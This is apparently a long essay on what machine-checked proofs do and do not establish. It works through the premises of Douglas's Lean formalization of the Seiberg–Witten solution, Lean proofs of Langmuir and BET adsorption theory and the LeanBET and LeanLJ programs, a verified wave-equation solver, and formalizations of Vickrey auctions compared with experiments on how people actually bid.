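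H6 had a less obvious version of the same fault, which Douglas found only after he had tightened the other premises. It says that F equals a known expression plus c₁Λ⁴ + c₂Λ⁸ + …, where the coefficients depend on a. At one fixed Λ, with no further restriction, anyone can take any F at all, subtract the known expression, divide by Λ⁴ and call the result c₁. The other coefficients can be zero. The premise was meant to describe a particular physical theory, but every prepotential satisfied it. What it had left out was that the true coefficients do not depend on Λ. Douglas expressed this as a scaling rule, which for SU(2) is

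cₖ(ta) = t^(2−4k) cₖ(a).

H5 had the opposite problem. It required a symmetry of order exactly 2N, which is 4 for SU(2), so the symmetry must take four applications to return everything to its starting place. But a linear map of the u-plane is multiplication by a number, and only 1 and −1 send the pair {Λ², −Λ²} to itself. Neither has order 4, so nothing could satisfy H5, and every SU(2) theorem that assumed it would have held trivially. The mistake came from a phrase in textbooks. The symmetry does have order 4 on the underlying field φ, but u behaves like φ², so multiplying φ by i only changes the sign of u. Douglas discovered this when he tried to prove that the real theory meets the condition.

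Every candidate theory satisfied H3 and H6, and none could satisfy H5. A premise that is always true does not make a theorem invalid, but it weakens any claim that a theory satisfying the premises exists, because every theory satisfies that premise. In a uniqueness theorem, such a premise excludes no theories, so another assumption must exclude the ones it was meant to.

To catch premises that are too easily satisfied, Douglas suggests asking, whenever a premise says "there exists", what stops someone from building the required object out of the thing the premise is supposed to constrain. Nothing stopped this with c₁. He therefore worded H7, which allows F to shift by a certain matrix when Λ changes, so that the same matrix has to work across the whole family.

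The test is also worth applying to the finished premises. As printed in the paper's appendix, H3 requires a second sheet and a relabelling of charges that connects it to the first. It does not require the second sheet to be the one reached by going around the singular point. For any a and a_D on the first sheet, one can therefore apply the relabelling to them and call the result the second sheet, so H3 still appears to rule nothing out.

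The printed H6 seems to overcorrect. The new scaling rule makes c₁ a constant divided by a², but the definition also requires every coefficient to be differentiable everywhere, including at a = 0, where 1/a² diverges. The constant must therefore be zero, and by the same reasoning so must all the later coefficients. Read literally, the definition allows no instanton corrections and excludes the Seiberg–Witten solution, which has them. Requiring differentiability only away from a = 0 would fix this for SU(2).

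Neither problem affects the SU(2) uniqueness theorem, which does not use these two definitions. The problems matter for the more general SU(N) theorems, which Douglas presents as a skeleton for future work. Those theorems rely on an axiom stating, in part, that any two theories satisfying the listed premises are equivalent. If H3 rules nothing out, that axiom covers more theories than he intended and is more likely to be false.

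The most reliable way to catch such faults is to prove in Lean that the explicit solution satisfies every premise as written. For SU(2), Douglas lists the prepotential and the check of H3 among the remaining tasks. An attempt to verify H6 for the actual solution would fail at the first instanton term.

### How Douglas checked the premises

Douglas checked every premise and definition that could be evaluated numerically, using Python code that shares nothing with the Lean files. The 278 checks, in nine suites, were run to between 30 and 40 digits. They test the theta-function identities, for example, and confirm that λ(i) = ½. To settle the formula 2Λ²/(u + Λ²) without relying on the literature, Douglas computed the periods of the curve directly and compared them with all six candidate formulas. In two cases the error was in the checking code, which once took a fractional power on the wrong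 branch and once was off by a factor of two.

Numerical checks are good at finding false equations, but they can't show that a true equation is useful. One set of axioms that Douglas proposed about elliptic integrals had passed 62 checks at 40-digit precision when an AI model, told to look for faults, found three gaps. One axiom guaranteed that a suitable value exists at each point, but not that the values can be chosen to vary smoothly from point to point. Some limits at the boundary were missing. An axiom about the covering did not specify which transformation belongs to which singular point.

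All three are omissions from the axioms, so no amount of sampling would have revealed them. The gap between having a value at each point and having one smooth choice for all points resembles the slip between separate bounds and a single bound in the Higgs theorem. Douglas rejected the axioms, corrected them and had them reviewed again. The project now checks whether Lean has proved each statement, whether the statement matches the source's meaning, and whether the intended theorems can be derived from it.

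Another mistake was that, for a while, the matrix describing one of the trips around a singular point was hyperbolic, when the physics requires it to be parabolic. All the proofs still worked, because the matrix had every property they used. Douglas concluded that one should check the properties that identify an object as well as those a proof needs.

Machines did much of this reviewing. Douglas developed the code and the paper with heavy use of Claude, and used Gemini and Codex for second opinions. It is hard to know how independent these opinions are, because models from different companies were presumably trained on many of the same textbooks, and so on the same misleading phrase about the symmetry in H5.

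### A finite list that took an expert to judge

The project supports the narrowing view in one way. Someone who doubts the Seiberg–Witten solution can now dispute a specific numbered premise, instead of facing a long argument that mixes mathematics with physical intuition. Douglas describes the physicist's remaining task as finite and inspectable, in place of "a diffuse act of faith".

A reader has to understand more than the eight lines, though, including the Lean definitions behind H0 to H7 and the dictionary. The SU(2) theorems also do not use all the premises in the form listed. For example, H2 and H3 enter the uniqueness proof as conditions on how τ behaves near each singular point, but they enter the proof that there is only one monopole–dyon pair as conditions on polynomials. Kodaira's classification, a classical theorem that the project cites without formalizing, justifies the translation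 into polynomial conditions. Douglas names Kodaira's table and the step from H3 to the local behaviour of τ as two links that a reader still has to take on trust.

The uniqueness theorem also needs careful reading, because it takes as a premise that both couplings satisfy λ(τ(u)) = 2Λ²/(u + Λ²), which is most of the answer. A separate theorem derives that equation from the physical conditions. Someone who read only the uniqueness theorem might conclude that Douglas had assumed what he set out to prove. The list of postulates alone doesn't show which theorem uses them.

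Judging the list also took rare expertise. Douglas has worked on these theories since the 1990s, and one of the phenomena he formalizes, the Argyres–Douglas point, bears his name. He still needed several rounds of review, and H6 was still faulty when he thought he had finished tightening the premises. The relocation view seems closer to the truth for this argument. Thirty years of agreement between independent calculations had left little doubt about the algebra, and the work went into stating precisely what physicists had been assuming.

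That work exposed the confusion about H5 and showed why there must be exactly one monopole–dyon pair, but it did not make the solution noticeably more probable. A reader who already accepts the solution because three independent routes lead to it has little reason to become more confident when Lean checks a derivation from premises chosen to yield it. The method should be more useful for a new argument that lacks such independent support.

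### Invented assumptions and other disciplines

Douglas is mainly concerned with new arguments, because AI systems now produce many derivations in physics. He holds that these systems typically err by inventing an assumption or losing a subtlety and presenting the result as if it had been derived, rather than by making algebra mistakes, which software can catch.

Douglas gives no data for this claim, and there is some evidence against it. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena reports that three of them have since been retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code. Three papers are too few to show what kind of error is typical, especially since a sign error is easier to demonstrate than a dubious premise. But they show that ordinary slips still reach publication when nobody formalizes the work. Douglas's claim is more convincing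 as a description of the errors that remain once a proof assistant has removed the bad steps.

In his own project, which was largely written with AI, H3 and H6 assumed too little, and H5 repeated a confusion from the human literature. "Invented assumption" doesn't quite describe these faults, and a reviewer looking only for extra premises would have missed all of them.

*Theoria* (2026) also addresses unjustified premises. Its system checks informal reasoning one step at a time and audits the starting point separately, because a premise can enter there without having to follow from anything. Everything in the starting point must appear in the text of the problem or merely restate it. This rule is sensible for an exam question, whose text fixes what may be assumed, but research physics has no such text, and deciding what may be assumed is part of the research.

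OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof gives a better idea of what human reviewers will face. The prose version runs to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*), so few people will ever read it all. Douglas sits on the committee of five physicists that examined it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement of November 25, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Here too, a computer could check the proof but experts had to check the wording of the theorem,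 even though the result was rigorous and did not rest on a list of physical postulates.

Douglas also says, in a single sentence and without an example, that his approach could be applied in many other disciplines. Similar practices exist elsewhere. In particle physics, *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for $R$-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) makes the hypotheses of its results explicit in Lean and relies on only the three standard axioms. In game theory, *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes a formalization in which an automatic test fails if the axioms behind any of its 56 declarations change. In philosophy, *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) cites work on an inconsistency in Gödel's ontological argument, a formal argument for the existence of God. If the argument's premises contradict each other,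 they are unsatisfiable, like the old H5.

The logical part of the method should therefore work in other fields. An economist can write premises as hypotheses, look for a model that satisfies them all, and check whether any "there exists" claim can be satisfied by an object constructed backwards from the desired result. The rest of the method depended on features of the Seiberg–Witten solution that few arguments share. Douglas chose it partly because its physical premises were already close to mathematics, and he could compare many of its formulas with calculations accurate to 40 digits. No such calculation can test a premise about how people bid at an auction, so the evidence has to come from watching bidders.

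## Gas adsorption theory and simulation code

Chemists can test their premises in the laboratory, but they often keep using premises they know are false. The theory of adsorption, the sticking of gas molecules to a solid surface, depends on several such premises. Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022) formalized its two classic models in *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*. The same group, led by Tyler Josephson at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, has since written working programs in Lean, so we can follow the argument from an idealized surface to a number that a chemist might publish.

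### Langmuir's formula

In 1918 Irving Langmuir pictured a surface as a set of identical sites. Each site holds at most one molecule, so the gas forms a single layer, and neighbouring molecules do not affect each other. Let P be the pressure, S the concentration of empty sites and A the concentration of occupied ones. Molecules land at a rate k_ad·P·S and leave at a rate k_d·A, where k_ad and k_d are constants. At equilibrium the two rates are equal:

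k_ad·P·S = k_d·A

Writing K for k_ad/k_d gives A = KPS, so the occupied fraction of the surface is

θ = A/(S + A) = KP/(1 + KP)

If K is 1 per bar, the gas covers half the surface at 1 bar and 90% of it at 9 bar.

The Lean proof requires more premises than this. In the shortest version of the theorem, Bobbin and colleagues assume the equilibrium equation and that S and k_d are not zero. Both conditions make physical sense. If k_d were zero, molecules would never leave the surface and K would be undefined. If S were zero, A would also be zero by the equilibrium equation, so there would be no surface to cover.

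The proof doesn't need a third condition, that S + A is not zero, which a chemist might expect because S + A is the denominator of θ. Lean defines x/0 as 0, so both sides of the formula are zero when A = −S. The proof's conditions are therefore those the algebra needs under Lean's conventions. Conditions based on the physics would require every quantity to be positive, which the paper points out would also be enough for the proof.

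A similar convention caused a problem when the group formalized the equations of motion. They first defined a constant function as one whose derivative is zero. But Lean also sets the derivative to zero wherever it doesn't exist, so a function that jumps from one value to another would have counted as constant. They fixed this by adding a premise that the motion is smooth.

Of Langmuir's three premises, only the single layer is easy to find in the theorem, in the count of sites S + A. The other two, that the sites are identical and that adsorbed molecules don't interact, are supposed to make K the same at every pressure. If neighbouring molecules attracted each other, for example, they would leave a crowded surface more slowly, and k_d would fall as the surface filled. However, the theorem deals with one pressure at a time. For any surface at any one pressure, setting k_d = 1 and k_ad = A/(PS)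 satisfies the equilibrium equation, so every surface obeys Langmuir's formula at that pressure for some K.

An experiment can test whether one K works at all pressures, but the theorem doesn't include that claim. A chemist adds it by applying the theorem repeatedly with the same constants. In the same paper, the formal version of Boyle's law (pressure times volume equals a constant k) does include the corresponding claim, because "there exists a k" comes before "for all states".

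### Adding more layers

Many gases pile up in several layers. In 1938 Stephen Brunauer, Paul Emmett and Edward Teller extended Langmuir's model to allow this, and chemists call the result BET theory. It assumes that layers can build up without limit and that every layer above the first binds equally strongly. The area covered by exactly i layers is then s₀Cxⁱ, where s₀ is the bare area, x is proportional to pressure, and C compares the binding of the first layer with that of the others. If V₀ is the volume of gas in one layer of unit area, adding up the layers gives

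total area = s₀(1 + Cx + Cx² + …) = s₀(1 − x + Cx)/(1 − x)

total volume = V₀s₀C(x + 2x² + 3x³ + …) = V₀s₀Cx/(1 − x)²

Dividing the volume by the area gives the BET formula:

volume/(V₀ × area) = Cx/((1 − x)(1 − x + Cx))

Both sums are finite only if x is less than 1, so the Lean proof needed that as a hypothesis. *LeanBET* (Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original derivation did not state it. The omission was harmless because x equals P/P₀, where P₀ is the pressure at which the gas condenses, and nobody uses the theory above that pressure.

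The step that identifies x with P/P₀ was less secure. Brunauer, Emmett and Teller argued that the adsorbed volume becomes infinite at P₀ and also at the pressure where x = 1, so the two pressures must be the same. Bobbin and colleagues observed that this works only if C is at least 1. For smaller C, the formula also becomes infinite at a second positive pressure, so an infinite volume no longer identifies a single pressure. They also lacked some of the library mathematics needed to formalize the argument, and they assumed x = P/P₀ as a premise, although the original paper had presented it as a conclusion.

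### False premises that are good enough

When one of the group described the BET proof to an experimentalist, the experimentalist replied, "but BET isn't accurate". Real surfaces have many kinds of sites, and layers cannot build up without limit in a pore a few molecules wide. Bobbin and colleagues accept that BET is inaccurate and claim only to have checked its logic.

Under Adams's rule, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Taken literally, the premise "all sites are identical" is almost certainly false of any real material, so its uncertainty is close to 1. The rule therefore gives no useful limit on the uncertainty of the calculated surface area, however carefully anyone checks the derivation.

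Chemists rely on a weaker premise, that a given material behaves nearly as BET theory predicts over some range of pressures. Whether this is true depends on the material. International guidelines suggest using pressures between about 5% and 30% of P₀. *Surface Area Estimation* reports that data for Portland cement fit the theory well in that range. But data for zeolites, minerals full of molecule-sized pores, imply negative values for quantities that must be positive. Zeolites satisfy the theory's consistency checks only at much lower pressures.

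Whether the premise is good enough also depends on the purpose. A manufacturer comparing two batches of the same powder can tolerate an error that affects both equally, but someone who needs the true surface area in square metres cannot.

Replacing exact premises with approximate ones also changes what has to be proved. LeanBET includes a proof that a material obeying the BET formula exactly gives an exactly straight line on the standard plot. It would take a separate theorem, with a bound on the error, to show that a material nearly satisfying the premises gives a nearly straight line or nearly the right area, but in practice chemists look at the plot instead.

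### Same data, different areas

To make this plot, chemists rearrange the BET formula. Let p be P/P₀, n the amount of gas adsorbed, and n_m the amount that would form exactly one layer. Then

p/(n(1 − p)) = 1/(n_m C) + p(C − 1)/(n_m C)

The left-hand side should be a straight line when plotted against p. If its slope is m and its intercept is b, then n_m = 1/(m + b), and multiplying n_m by the area each molecule covers gives the surface area. Real data are straight over only part of the plot, so somebody has to choose which points to fit.

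Osterrieth, Rampersad and colleagues (2021), in *How Reproducible Are Surface Areas Calculated from the BET Equation?*, tested how much this choice matters. They sent 18 isotherms (measurements of the amount adsorbed at each pressure) to 61 laboratories (60 in the preprint) and asked each to calculate the areas however it saw fit. Although they all had the same data and equation, hardly any two groups reported the same area for any isotherm. For every material, the highest and lowest reported areas differed by at least 300 square metres per gram. For NU-1104, a very porous compound of metal and organic parts, they ranged from 1,757 to 9,341 square metres per gram, more than a fivefold difference.

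The cause was the choice of fitting range. About 90% of the groups reported using the Rouquerol criteria, a set of checks meant to exclude bad ranges. In the LeanBET version there are four:

- n(1 − p) must never fall as pressure rises within the range.
- C and n_m must be positive.
- The pressure at which the first layer is complete must lie inside the range.
- That pressure must agree to within 20% with the model's own prediction, p = 1/(√C + 1).

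These checks are tedious to apply by hand, and several ranges can pass them all. Osterrieth and colleagues wrote a program called BETSI that tries every possible range. For one material, NU-1105, only one of 9,409 ten-point ranges passed, and a person would be very unlikely to find it by hand. For NU-1104, the ranges that passed gave areas within 235 square metres per gram of each other, so most of the disagreement for that material came from ranges that failed the checks. For other materials, such as MIL-101, many ranges passed and the areas still varied widely.

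BETSI settles such cases by keeping the ranges that end at the highest pressure and picking the one with the smallest percentage error in the fourth check. This gives everyone the same answer, but the extra rule is a convention and does not follow from BET theory. Osterrieth and colleagues stress that BETSI does not make an area "true". *Gas Sorption Measurements in MOFs*, a tutorial for beginners, still describes the choice of range as the most critical step and advises users to check the ranges that commercial instruments select.

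The laboratories chose different ranges, and the range was a premise of the calculation. Checking the derivation would not have made their areas agree, because each could have calculated its area correctly from the range it chose. BETSI removed the disagreement by selecting the range with one written rule that others can dispute.

LeanBET is a version of BETSI with proofs. Ugwuanyi and colleagues proved that the program considers every range of at least two points, fits each one by least squares, and makes a final choice that obeys the extra rule. LeanBET agreed with BETSI to machine precision on 18 of 19 test isotherms. On the other, for a material called UiO-66, the two differed by 0.03%. That is trivial next to a factor of five, but the group could not explain the difference, even with the proofs.

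The proofs also did not fully determine the program's behaviour. An early version of LeanBET estimated values between data points with straight lines, where BETSI uses smooth curves. Both methods satisfied every theorem, but they sometimes led to different fitting ranges. The group noticed the difference only when they compared LeanBET's results with BETSI's.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

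The theorems in LeanBET are about real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but the program uses floating-point numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. This can change the result of a calculation. For example, in real arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ is 1, but in ordinary floating-point arithmetic it is 0, because the computer cannot store 10¹⁶ + 1 exactly.

The group had already met this problem with LeanLJ, a program for molecular simulation that Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues (2025) describe in *Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs*. LeanLJ computes the energy of atoms in a box using the Lennard-Jones potential:

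V(r) = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶]

Here r is the distance between two atoms, σ sets their size, and ε sets the strength of their attraction. To save time, the program ignores pairs further apart than a cutoff r_c and adds an average correction for them. The group proved, among other things, that a faster way of computing the powers gives the same energy, that the list of pairs has the right length, and that the correction equals the integral it replaces.

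To connect these proofs to a program that runs, they wrote each function once for an unspecified type of number and listed the operations that the type must supply. Lean can prove theorems about the function for real numbers and run it on floating-point numbers. Sharing one definition prevents the formula from changing between the proof and the program. However, somebody still has to supply the operations for each type, and Lean doesn't check that the two sets match. If one set rounded 0.5 up and the other rounded it down, the proofs wouldn't reveal the difference. The group also sometimes called a separate floating-point function by mistake, so the program ran code that the proofs did not cover.

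For these reasons they also tested the program. On four reference configurations from the US standards agency NIST, with between 30 and 800 atoms, the program's energies matched all five or six digits that NIST gives. The tests also exposed an error in an early version, which had failed to read all the atoms from the input file. Its energies were wrong even though every theorem was still true.

Ugwuanyi and colleagues nevertheless write that their confidence comes from the theorems and not from the agreement with NIST. That is reasonable for the functions they proved theorems about, but too strong for the whole program, since checking against the reference values exposed a mistake that no theorem covered. Neither the theorems nor the tests would stop a user from entering the wrong σ for a new gas or applying the Lennard-Jones potential to molecules it describes badly.

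### What a check on units adds

LeanLJ treats every quantity as a plain real number, so Lean lets one function, written to move an atom's position back into the box, also accept the difference between two positions. The group were dissatisfied with this.

A clearer example is in the printed paper, which defines the Lennard-Jones function with inputs in the order r, r_c, ε, σ but supplies them in the order ε, σ, r, r_c in its theorem about the cutoff. Lean would accept the theorem's statement as well-formed, although it is false. With ε = σ = 1, r_c = 2 and r = 3, the theorem requires an energy of 0, but the function returns 48,384. Lean's kernel would reject any proof of the theorem as printed, so the code that Lean checked must differ from the printed code.

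A system of units would reject the statement before anyone tried to prove it. It records each quantity's dimension as powers of mass, length and time. Energy is mass × length² ÷ time², so its powers are (1, 2, −2), while a distance has (0, 1, 0). Multiplying two quantities adds their powers, and only quantities with equal powers can be added or compared. Since ε is an energy, it cannot replace the distance r.

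Checking dimensions alone does not catch errors in unit conversion. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied values in pound-force seconds and another read them as newton-seconds, which have the same dimension. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (2026) covers both dimensions and conversion, and much of it is proved in Lean. Claude drafted the text and wrote much of the Lean code under the author's direction. According to the acknowledgments, reviews repeatedly found that the text claimed more than the proofs established, and each time Claude strengthened the code.

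Many mistakes leave an equation's units correct. In the Lennard-Jones formula, σ/r is a pure number, so changing the power 12 to 11 or dropping the 4 doesn't affect the units. Another theorem in the LeanLJ paper prints two atoms' positions and the size of the box in the wrong order, but all three are lengths. The first submitted version of the Langmuir paper had S in one equation where it needed S + A, and both are concentrations. Its authors and the peer reviewers missed the mistake, but a reader of the preprint found it. The mistake was only in the prose, so it didn't affect the Lean proof.

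### A program with a proved error bound

LeanBET and LeanLJ test the step from real numbers to floating-point numbers rather than proving it. In *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution*, Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2011) used Rocq to prove that step as well, for a C program that simulates sound waves in one dimension. They believed theirs was the first fully machine-checked program of this kind.

The wave equation, ∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x², describes a disturbance u travelling at speed c. A computer cannot store u at every point, so the program uses a grid with spacing Δx in space and Δt in time. Writing uᵢᵏ for the value at point i and time step k, it replaces the derivatives with differences:

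(uᵢᵏ⁺¹ − 2uᵢᵏ + uᵢᵏ⁻¹)/Δt² = c²(uᵢ₊₁ᵏ − 2uᵢᵏ + uᵢ₋₁ᵏ)/Δx²

The program solves this for uᵢᵏ⁺¹ and repeats. Replacing derivatives with differences introduces discretization error, which would remain even with perfect arithmetic. Floating-point calculation adds rounding error.

Boldo and colleagues proved that the discretization error is bounded by a constant times Δx² + Δt², so halving both steps cuts the bound to a quarter. The proof assumes that the true solution is smooth and that cΔt/Δx stays below 1. *Formal Proof of a Wave Equation Resolution Scheme* (2010), from an earlier stage of the project, dealt with this error alone. Much of the difficulty lay in stating the result, because textbooks write that the error is "of order Δx² + Δt²" without making clear whether the same constant has to work at every grid point. The proof needs a single constant for the whole grid.

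Rounding errors are harder to control because each one feeds into all later steps. Suppose every step adds an error of at most e. If we assume the worst at each step, the bound on the total grows about 2.4 times per step, and within 40 steps it is larger than the wave itself. But the errors obey the same formula as the wave, and adding that formula up over the whole grid shows that the effects of a single error sum to l + 1 times its size after l steps. None of these effects is negative, a fact for which *Trusting Computations* (2012) credits help from Manuel Kauers, Veronika Pillwein and Bruno Salvy. So at any one point, the total after k steps is at most

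e(1 + 2 + … + (k + 1)) = e(k + 1)(k + 2)/2

The proved value of e is 78 × 2⁻⁵², which gives a rounding error of at most 78 × 2⁻⁵³ × (k + 1)(k + 2). This bound is about 0.000000009 after a thousand steps and 0.009 after a million. A finer grid reduces the discretization error but needs more steps, which raises the bound on the rounding error, so anyone choosing a grid needs to know both.

The table follows the three programs from the physical system to the computer.

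| Link | LeanBET | LeanLJ | Wave program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical system → equation | Judged from experiments | Judged from experiments | Judged from experiments |
| Equation → numerical method | Straight-line form proved; fitting rules chosen | Average correction proved equal to its integral; cutoff chosen | Proved, with a bound on the discretization error |
| Numerical method → program with real numbers | Main steps proved | Selected properties proved | Proved |
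| Real numbers → floating-point numbers | Tested | Tested | Proved, with a bound on the rounding error |
| Source code → running computer | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |

For the wave program, a reviewer can skip the three middle links and concentrate on the first, as the narrowing view suggests. Its premises are few and familiar to physicists. The equation ignores friction, so its waves never die away, and it assumes the disturbance is small. The smoothness condition also matters, because the proved bound on the discretization error depends on it. The same equation describes a vibrating string, but the bound does not apply to a plucked string, which starts with a sharp corner where the finger pulls it.

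## Second-price auctions: a verified theorem and real bidders

Economic premises are about people, who know the rules and adjust to them, whereas friction acts on a sound wave whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about it. Auctions make a good test case because their best-known theorem has a proof short enough to follow in full, several teams have checked it by computer, and economists have observed how people bid.

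In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey showed that a bidder can never do better than by bidding what the item is worth to them. This appeals to a regulator selling radio spectrum. If every firm bids honestly, each licence goes to the firm that values it most, and nobody has to guess what rivals will do.

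### The proof by cases

Suppose an item is worth $100 to a bidder. The table shows what the bidder gains from three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | Bid $80 | Bid $100 | Bid $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| $90 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| $110 | $0 | $0 | −$10 |
| $130 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In every row, the honest bid of $100 does at least as well as the others. A low bid can lose an item that was worth buying, and a high bid can win one that costs too much. Neither changes the price when the bidder wins.

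The general proof works the same way. Let v be the bidder's value and H the highest rival bid.

- If the honest bid wins, then H is at most v, and the gain is v − H, which is zero or more. Any other winning bid gives the same gain, because the price is still H. A losing bid gives zero, which is no better.
- If the honest bid loses, then H is at least v, and the gain is zero. Any other losing bid also gives zero. A winning bid would cost H, so the gain would be v − H, which is zero or less.

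These cases cover every possibility, including ties. Economists call honest bidding a weakly dominant strategy here, meaning no other bid does better, whatever the rivals bid.

A bidder in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, has a harder problem. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, give the standard answer for N bidders who care only about their average gain and whose values are spread evenly from zero to some maximum. A bidder who values the item at v should bid v(N − 1)/N, which is $80 if v is $100 and there are five bidders. This is the best bid only if rivals follow the same formula.

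### Vickrey's theorem in four systems

The ForMaRE project, based mainly at the University of Birmingham, set out in 2012 to bring machine-checked proof to economics. *The ForMaRE Project* (Lange, Rowat and Kerber, 2013) reports that computer scientists had done nearly all the earlier formalization in the field. The team began with Vickrey's theorem, and *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers* (Lange, Caminati and colleagues, 2013) describes writing it in four systems.

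Their source was a survey by the economist Eric Maskin, which states the theorem in two sentences and proves it in six. Before writing any code, they expanded this into nine definitions and a proof by cases. Their first version had nine cases, which were so tedious to work through in Isabelle that they rearranged the proof into the four above.

| System | What it demanded | Result |
|---|---|---|
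| Isabelle | Three more definitions and seven auxiliary lemmas | Proved; checks in seconds |
| Mizar | A proof written out in full by an expert | Proved; checks in seconds |
| CASL with automated provers | Extra lemmas to guide the search, each restating all its assumptions | Proved; takes about an hour |
| Theorema | Notation close to a textbook's | Statements only, because the new version lacked some inference rules |

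After compression, the three complete formalizations were 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as the detailed paper version. Formalizing the theorem revealed no errors in it, but did reveal a missing condition, that there must be at least two bidders, because a lone bidder has no second-highest bid to pay. The standard literature largely overlooks this condition. The team had to either require at least two bidders or define the highest of no bids as zero.

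They also had to prove that the auction has exactly one winner and that the bids determine the outcome, neither of which was obvious from the definitions on paper.

A later result from the project is more useful to auction designers. In *Set Theory or Higher Order Logic to Represent Auction Concepts in Isabelle?*, Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2014) prove that, under some general conditions, honest bidding is dominant exactly when a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they win. The seller can therefore add a reserve price, a minimum below which the item stays unsold, without giving anyone a reason to bid dishonestly. The winner pays the larger of the reserve and the highest rival bid, and cannot influence either.

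However, the seller cannot always hand all the money back. *Budget Imbalance Criteria for Auctions* (Caminati, Kerber and Rowat, 2014) proves a general version of a known result. If the rule for fees and rebates treats all bidders alike, the payments in a Vickrey auction cannot sum to zero for every set of bids. This matters to business partners who want to auction a shared asset among themselves and keep all the proceeds.

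### What the verified code guarantees

Spectrum regulators sell many licences at once, and a firm may want a pair of licences much more than either alone. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends Vickrey's idea to bids on combinations. It chooses the allocation with the highest total of bids and charges each winner for the harm they do to the others, which is the highest total the others could have reached without that winner minus the total they actually get.

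*Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (Caminati, Kerber and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two items. Bidder 1 bids 2 for the pair, and bidders 2 and 3 each bid 2 for either item alone. The best allocation gives one item each to bidders 2 and 3, for a total of 4. Without bidder 2, the highest possible total would be 2. Bidder 3's bid already contributes 2 to the best allocation, so bidder 2 pays the difference, which is zero. Bidder 3 also pays nothing, by the same calculation.

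The team defined this auction in Isabelle and generated a program in the language Scala from the definitions. The main theorems, which Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2025) list in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) Auctions*, establish that

- the auction picks exactly one winning allocation, using random numbers to break ties;
- no item goes to two bidders;
- only items in the sale change hands;
- the chosen allocation has the highest possible total of bids;
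- no bidder pays a negative price;
- the definitions used to generate the program agree with the textbook-style ones.

The last of these was unfinished in 2013. The hypotheses in the source file, *Theory CombinatorialAuction*, are mild. They require finitely many bidders and at least one item, with no item listed twice. The theorem about the highest total also requires the seller's own bids to be zero.

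Another theorem in the file, `vcgpDefiniteness`, is weaker than its name suggests. It states that exactly one number equals the price. Every function in Isabelle returns exactly one value, so this would be true of any pricing formula, including a wrong one. A comment in the file describes the theorem as trivial. The substantive result is the theorem that there is a single winning allocation, on which the price depends.

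The list doesn't include the result that honest bidding, or bidding one's value, is best. This result can't be stated in the formalization, which includes the bids but not the bidders' values. In *A Foundational Framework for the Specification and Verification of Mechanism Design*, Jouvelot and Gallego Arias (2022) proved it in Rocq for the general VCG auction, then extended it to a faster version for online advertising by proving that the two correspond. *Tie breaking rules in VCG mechanism design* (2026) adds a way of handling equal bids that keeps honest bidding dominant. *Double Auctions* (2024) extends checked proofs to markets with many buyers and sellers, and AI-built libraries such as *EconCSLib* (2026) cover other auction designs.

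The Scala program still needs unverified code around it to read bids and display prices. It also works by listing every possible allocation. With ten items and ten bidders, each item can go to any of the bidders or stay with the seller, so there are about 26 billion allocations. The program is a reliable reference for small cases, but too slow for a large spectrum sale.

### Where the premises are

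Somebody who wants to predict what will happen in a real second-price auction has to assume at least five things about the people in it:

1. The bidders know what the item is worth to them.
2. They care only about their own gain.
3. They do not collude.
4. They understand that honest bidding is best.
5. They trust the auctioneer to apply the rule.

None of these appears as a hypothesis in Vickrey's theorem. In the version by Lange and colleagues, the first two are in the definition of a bidder's payoff, where the winner gets a fixed value minus the price and everyone else gets zero. The third is in the definition of a dominant strategy, which compares bids that one person could make alone. The fifth is in the definition of the auction, where the price equals the second-highest bid. An axiom report would list none of them, for the same reasons as in the kinetic-energy example.

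The fourth premise isn't in the formalization. The theorem proves that no other bid does better than an honest one, and the reader has to add that people will therefore bid honestly. The theorem's other half, that the item goes to whoever values it most, depends on this premise because it assumes honest bids.

### Students who bid too much

Kagel and Levin tested the fourth premise on MBA students and senior economics students at the University of Houston. In each round, a student drew a value at random between $0 and $28.30 and bid against four or nine others. Everyone started with $10 and kept their profits. After each round the experimenters showed the students all the bids next to the values.

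With five bidders, 67% of the bids in second-price auctions were more than five cents above the bidder's value and 27% were within five cents of it. With ten bidders, the figures were 58% and about a third. Students typically bid about a dollar above their value, whatever it was. Practice did not help much, and only 2 of 21 students bid exactly their value in at least the last five rounds.

Kagel and Levin think the students never asked what they would gain by winning with a bid above their value, which is the question the proof answers. The students also got little corrective feedback from the auctions. With five bidders, the winner lost money about a quarter of the time, so any one student lost money in only about one round in twenty. A student who bid too high usually either lost the auction anyway or won at a price below their value.

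If every student had overbid by the same dollar, the student with the highest value would still have won every time, at a higher price. But some students overbid more than others, so the student with the highest value won only about 79% of the second-price auctions. That is slightly lower than the 82% in the first-price auctions, even though bidders have no dominant strategy there.

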